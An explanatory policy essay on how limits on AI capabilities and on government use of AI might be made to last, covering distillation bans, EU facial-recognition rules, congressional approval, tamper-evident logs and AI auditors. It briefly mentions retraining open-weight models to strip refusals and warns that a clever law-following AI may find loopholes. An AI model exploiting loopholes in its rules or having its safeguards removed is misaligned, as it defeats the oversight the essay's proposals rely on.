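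The ban on distillation is a use restriction that protects a capability. Like other use restrictions, it is hard to enforce, because a question asked to train a rival model looks like any other question, and a developer can spread its requests over thousands of accounts. But the American companies have a strong commercial reason to enforce the ban, and they can see the requests. A source told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5. This is some evidence that a use restriction can work when its enforcer can monitor the use and wants to stop it.

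Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, as Constantin notes, or see what people do with them. It also loses much of its ability to update the safeguards, according to AsiaOne. A licence could still forbid some uses, but the developer wouldn't know if anyone broke it and couldn't cut off their access. Only the law would still bind a user who ignored the licence, and the police would have to find that user to enforce it.

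A model's size offers a little protection because larger models cost more to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page. If each takes one byte, the weights need ten Nvidia B300 chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. The Business Times put the price of renting a B300 in late November at $7.19 an hour, so ten would cost about $72 an hour. That is too much for most hobbyists, but a criminal group or a government could easily afford it.

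Publishing a model's weights also weakens limits on government use. An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can download an open-weight model, retrain it to remove its refusals and run it on its own computers. No company could then object or cut off the service, as Anthropic could in principle have done. But open weights also let researchers examine a model, let small organisations use it to find flaws in their own software, and prevent a few companies from deciding who gets the technology. A ban on publishing would sacrifice these benefits even if it worked.

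AsiaOne reports that draft Chinese export controls would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. But *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases.

### Delay, fewer holders or prevention?

None of these limits has clearly prevented a capability from spreading. Chip controls and filtering mainly delay the spread, while gated release temporarily reduces how many people and organizations have the capability. Compute thresholds do neither by themselves, but a government can use them to identify which companies to watch.

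Suppose the 50,000 units of harm and 10,000 units of legitimate value in the earlier worked example were spread evenly over five years, and a ban held for nine months before the capability became available to everyone. The ban would prevent 7,500 units of harm and sacrifice 1,500 units of value, for a net benefit of 6,000. A use rule that sacrificed 100 units over the same five years would have a larger net benefit if it stopped more than 12.2% of the harm.

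Delay is worth much more if people use it to prepare. If defenders spent the nine months making repairs that halved all the later harm, the ban's net benefit would rise to 27,250, less the cost of the repairs. If the repairs cost nothing, the use rule would have to stop about 55% of the harm to match the ban. The case for capability limits is therefore stronger for software flaws, which people can fix, than for biological weapons when the limit relies on developing a defence within nine months. For biology, the restriction has to last much longer or slow down a later step, such as making the pathogen.

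The numbers also depend on the assumption that a use rule works equally well whether or not the capability has spread. But a company can monitor customers on its own service, not people running published weights on their own hardware. Limiting a capability to a few suppliers can therefore make rules on its use more effective, even if the limit can't keep out a determined rival for long.

Most of these limits don't apply to the governments that write them. The EU's act doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's exempts lawful federal activity. American chip controls don't stop American agencies from buying chips. Gated release can give officials access to a model before the public, as with the NSA's reported use of Mythos.

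Filtering, by contrast, also limits officials, because a model that never learned something lacks that knowledge whoever uses it. But a government can ask for an unfiltered version, or retrain the model if it has the weights. These limits may give citizens several useful months of protection against criminals with AI, but they offer much less protection against the state, because its agencies can keep buying the chips and using the models.

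## How could limits on the use of AI be made to last?

While Congress failed to agree on a rule about data brokers, agencies kept buying location records. A limit on AI could reverse that default by requiring a new law before an agency starts a restricted use, so that deadlock in Congress would leave the limit in place.

### Ban first, then approve one system at a time

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes such a rule for the US government's own AI. The title refers to the Senate's power to approve or reject the president's senior appointments. O'Keefe argues that if a few AI systems can do nearly all of a department's work, their design matters at least as much as who heads the department.

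Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", areas of government work where abuse would be dangerous and hard to undo. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Using AI in these areas would then be illegal by default. Congress would approve two exceptions in advance, one for narrow AI systems and one for developing and testing prototypes.

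Suppose the Justice Department wants a system that combines purchased data, camera footage, intelligence files and mortgage applications, looks for possible crimes and recommends people for prosecution. O'Keefe worries that a government could point such a system at its opponents and ignore its friends. Under his proposal, the department would go through these steps:

1. It builds and tests a prototype with money from Congress, and briefs the relevant committees.
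2. The president sends Congress a report on the model, its safeguards, its test results, who may operate it and for what purposes.
3. Technical experts in a new congressional office, with separate staff for each party, examine the plan.
4. Congress negotiates changes and votes on an ordinary bill, which can set an expiry date and list the modifications allowed later.
5. If the bill becomes law, the department may use that system. The ban still covers all the others.

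Officials who wilfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who wilfully helped them.

The Wiretap Act similarly bans interception and then lists exceptions, and it has lasted better than most surveillance laws. O'Keefe's own precedents have a mixed record. The Posse Comitatus Act bars the regular military from domestic law enforcement without express authority. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that troops in Los Angeles had broken it, but the ruling came nearly three months after they arrived, and an appeals court put his order on hold. The Antideficiency Act bans officials from spending money that Congress hasn't provided. No one appears to have ever been convicted under it, yet agencies send staff home when their funding lapses, so officials can take a default ban seriously even without convictions.

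The exception for narrow AI is the proposal's weakest point. O'Keefe includes it because narrow systems seem unlikely to displace enough civil servants to be destabilising. But facial recognition and a program that only matches phones to home addresses are both narrow, and either could be very useful for tracking protesters. An agency might also call a live operation a test, much as the Justice Department once argued that nearly every American's phone records were "relevant" to terrorism.

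O'Keefe concedes that a gridlocked Congress might block useful systems. Approvals need expiry dates because gridlock would also make a bad one hard to repeal. Repealing it over a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

### Europe's ban on live facial recognition

The EU's AI Act has applied a ban with exceptions to the police since February 2025. Article 5, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, prohibits them from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places. This mainly means live facial recognition. Police may use it only where strictly necessary for:

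- finding missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

These exceptions exist only in countries that pass a law adopting them. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. They must also report each use to two regulators. No official may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a match.

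WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out that Article 5 of the EU AI Act doesn't ban selling real-time biometric identification systems or putting them into service. It restricts only their use, so police can own the cameras and software but need permission to run them. A government that decided to ignore the rule would already have the equipment.

Police can also record video and search it later. The act counts a short delay as "real-time" to stop officers from evading the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it treats searches of older footage as high-risk, so they are legal with safeguards. A 2026 amendment postponed those safeguards by 16 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives the new start date for high-risk systems in biometrics and law enforcement as 2 December 2027.

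There is little public evidence yet that anyone has enforced the Article 5 ban against a police force. Companies that break Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides how far fines apply to its own public bodies. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, acknowledges delays in setting up national oversight.

An early test of Article 5 of the EU AI Act came in Hungary, where parliament banned Pride marches in March 2025 and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending was punishable only by a fine, and rights groups argued that using facial recognition for this violated Article 5. The government had a possible defence, because Hungarian police send still images to a national institute for comparison, which may be too slow to count as the "real-time" identification that Article 5 restricts. Tens of thousands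 of people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they wouldn't fine the marchers.

The 2026 amendment also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December. A company may not market a system intended for such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards, and no one may use any system to make them. Developers may still build the underlying ability to generate images. EU law therefore limits both access to "nudification" apps and their use, but it limits only the use of live facial recognition by police.

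### Judges and expiry dates

A rule could require an AI system to refuse any request about a particular American unless the user supplies a valid court order. Laperruque and Onek proposed something similar for video in 2016. They thought it was too late to keep cameras out of public places, so they wanted police to get a warrant before creating a digital face print or using one to search live or stored footage.

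The wiretap orders and the NSA's phone records suggest that advance approval by judges works better than approval within an agency. But AI makes a "search" harder to define. An FBI agent using an ordinary database types in a name, while an analyst using a model might ask who financed a protest, and the model might run thousands of searches to answer. The judge would have to approve the question, and the software would have to stop when it reached an American the order didn't cover. A model trained on intercepted messages could answer from its weights without searching anything, so the rule would have to cover training too.

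AI could also overwhelm the judges. The work of preparing FISA applications once limited the number that officials could file. If a model drafts each application in minutes, a court might receive thousands and approve them with little thought. Congress could respond by requiring a named official to swear to the facts in each one, or by capping the number of applications.

Expiry dates have sometimes ended a power. The expanded version of section 215 of the Patriot Act, which had supported the phone-records programme, lapsed in March 2020. Congress did not renew it, but investigations already under way could continue. Section 702 has outlived its own expiry date for a similar reason. An expiry date for an AI system should therefore end the operation itself, and approval should also lapse if the agency switches to a substantially different model.

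A vote on renewal puts little pressure on an agency that can no longer work without the system. If AI has replaced most of the agency's analysts, legislators will be reluctant to turn the system off. Congress could require the agency to keep enough trained staff to work without it for a few months, at some cost.

### Building the limit into the system

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to rewrite the record of what an agency did. After each request, the software calculates a short fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

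fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

A hash function turns text into a fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each fingerprint in the agency's log is computed from its entry and the previous fingerprint, so if an official alters entry 501 in a log of 10,000, the last 9,500 fingerprints no longer match. The official could recalculate them all, so the agency must regularly send the latest one to a court or inspector, who can later compare it with the log.

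Browser makers use this method to watch the companies that issue security certificates for websites. In 2015 Google found from public logs that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's own site without permission. The method can't reveal actions that the software never recorded, such as the FBI's uncounted searches. It also doesn't check whether the reason an officer typed was true.

Keeping a model on the supplier's servers, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon, also prevents the agency using it from retraining it. But the supplier then holds sensitive records that thieves might want, and a government can order the supplier to cooperate, as the US government did with phone companies under CALEA.

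Developers could also train models to refuse illegal orders. LawAI held a workshop on such "law-following AI" in Cambridge in August 2025, where participants discussed using it in government. Such a model could restore some of the resistance an agency loses when it replaces people with AI. But the model often lacks the facts to judge whether an order is legal. A request to match phones with addresses may be legal only with a warrant, and the model has to rely on whoever tells it that the warrant exists. O'Keefe, who has argued for law-following AI, also warns that a clever system will be good at finding loopholes. The use of purchased location data would be an obvious example.

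Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, object that reliance on private AI moves policymaking from Congress and the civil service into procurement contracts, with no public input. This is a serious problem for technical limits, because a company that trains a model to refuse some requests is deciding how officials may do their work, and it can change those limits with a software update. Legislators could take back part of the decision by writing the rule themselves and requiring the company to publish how it implements the rule. The company would keep some judgment, because no statute can describe every request. O'Keefe's proposal helps with this, since Congress would examine how a particular system behaves before approving it, much as senators question a nominee.

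### Inspectors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. The company compared these staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organisations can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

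Access like this could reveal dangers that a company's published policies omit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) complained that California's law had no strong requirement for outside verification, and that a company could abandon a safety commitment just by publishing a new policy. But the new inspectors have access because the companies agreed to it. Even bank examiners, who have legal powers, can be too slow. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors.

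The federal government is moving towards compulsory inspection. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also compares three proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

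| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

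The SAFE AI Act draft also covers models that a company uses only internally. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make developers limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, so the draft contains a capability restriction as well as a system of inspection. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues regard as the draft's biggest problem.

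Inspection also requires staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release will be weak if CAISI can't keep up with releases. It suggests that government-run testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to LawAI.

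None of these inspectors would necessarily see what a government agency does with a model after buying it. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft would answer to the commerce secretary, who works for the same president as the FBI and the Pentagon. They may be independent enough to check a private company, but checking the state's own use requires inspectors whom the president can't dismiss, as the privacy board's loss of its quorum in 2025 shows. Congress could put those inspectors in an office it controls, such as the Government Accountability Office, and give them direct access to the agencies' logs.

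### What happens after a breach?

Courts could exclude evidence that police found through an illegal AI search, as they do with illegal wiretaps. For this to work, the defence has to know that AI was involved. The detective in Randal Reid's case never mentioned facial recognition to the judge, so police would also have to be required to disclose their use of AI. The exclusion rule would also have to cover evidence found by following leads from an illegal search, or investigators could use the search to find a suspect and then collect other evidence for the trial. As with wiretaps, exclusion would do little to restrain an agency that never goes to court.

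Private lawsuits have changed how companies behave. A 2008 Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their face scans without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. In another, Clearview AI agreed in 2022 to stop selling most private companies nationwide access to its database of billions of photographs from the internet. But the Illinois law exempts state and local government, and suing over secret surveillance is much harder. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it couldn't prove that anyone had intercepted their messages. An AI law could make such lawsuits easier by requiring agencies to tell people about unlawful searches and by setting a fixed payment, so that victims needn't prove a financial loss.

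People inside an organisation are often the first to know when it breaks limits on AI use. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared involved conduct that was still legal.

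California's SB 53 protects some AI whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text mainly covers employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, so an engineer who happens to find a problem might not qualify. The Great American AI Act draft would have protected workers across the industry, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. To cover government uses of AI, whistleblower protections would also have to include agency staff and contractors and give them a secure way to report classified abuses to Congress.

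### How does AI differ from wiretapping?

A wiretap does one thing, so the Wiretap Act could regulate interception without listing every purpose. A general-purpose model has countless uses, which favours rules that forbid a result, such as tracking a person without a court order, over a list of forbidden uses or a ban on the whole model. The range of uses also helps enforcers, because if many agencies rent the same model from the same supplier, a single set of logs can cover work that they once did in hundreds of separate offices.

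AI can also replace the staff who might have objected or leaked, the danger Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described. O'Keefe adds that soldiers and civil servants fear prosecution, but an AI system would not. Miller Center's *Losing public law values* likewise predicts that AI will weaken checks such as leaks and disagreements between agencies. Secrecy adds to the problem. Patel (2025) notes in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* that most national security work with AI happens in classified settings.

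Suppose an illegal programme needs 200 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If AI reduces the staff to ten, the chance falls to about 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because real employees influence one another and may never see the whole operation, and SHAMROCK stayed secret for 30 years. Still, replacing staff with AI strengthens the case for limiting who may hold a system, since fewer people could report a holder who broke the rules.

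Rules on use are easier to enforce when auditors use AI. In 2021 the FBI ran almost 3 million searches for information about Americans, far more than lawyers could review. If the explanation for each search and its supporting documents totaled 2,000 tokens, a model could read them all for about $6,000 at the price assumed earlier. It could also compare an officer's stated reason with the case file, which a filter for forbidden words can't do.

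People would still need to check the AI auditors' results. Suppose the model catches 90% of improper searches and wrongly flags 5% of proper ones. At the FBI's 2025 volume, with 0.75% of searches improper, it would flag about 420 searches, including 50 of the 56 improper ones. At the 2021 volume, with 4% improper, it would flag about 249,000, or 27 times as many searches as Justice Department lawyers reviewed in the year after the 2024 law. AI auditing therefore works best alongside rules that keep the number of searches low. It also depends on who controls the auditor, because an agency that runs its own could adjust it to overlook the searches it wants to make.

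### A scheme that limits holders and uses

One law could combine these features. Congress would ban federal agencies from using AI to identify, track or profile Americans unless a statute approved the particular system. The ban would cover narrow tools, purchased data, and results from other agencies or private camera networks, because police in San Francisco and New Orleans avoided local limits by relying on outsiders.

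The limit on holders would let only a few named units use an approved system, which would run on the supplier's servers so that the units could not copy or retrain the model. Databases would stay separate until a judge allowed a unit to combine them. The limit on uses would require a court order for each investigation of an American, with a short emergency exception like Europe's. The supplier would check only that a valid order covered the request, and a judge would settle disputes, so the supplier could not veto lawful operations.

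If a military intelligence office asked the system to identify everyone whose phone had been at an anti-war march in Chicago, it would refuse and log the request. If a judge had approved a search for two suspected foreign agents, the system could look for their phones but could not list the other marchers. The court and a congressional inspector would hold digital fingerprints of the log so that they could detect changes to it. A separate AI auditor would read every request, and people would review the ones it flagged and a random sample of the rest. Approval would end after three years or a major change of model, and the agency would then have to stop using the system and delete its output.

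The scheme would slow some legitimate investigations, and officials would sometimes miss a connection that an unrestricted search would have found. An agency could still evade it by secretly running an open-weight model on its own computers. The agency would need chips, data and at least a few willing people, and any of these might attract an inspector's attention or lead to a leak. The scheme would also depend on Congress refusing requests for broad approvals after an attack. Congress loosened FISA quickly in 2007, when intelligence officials asked.
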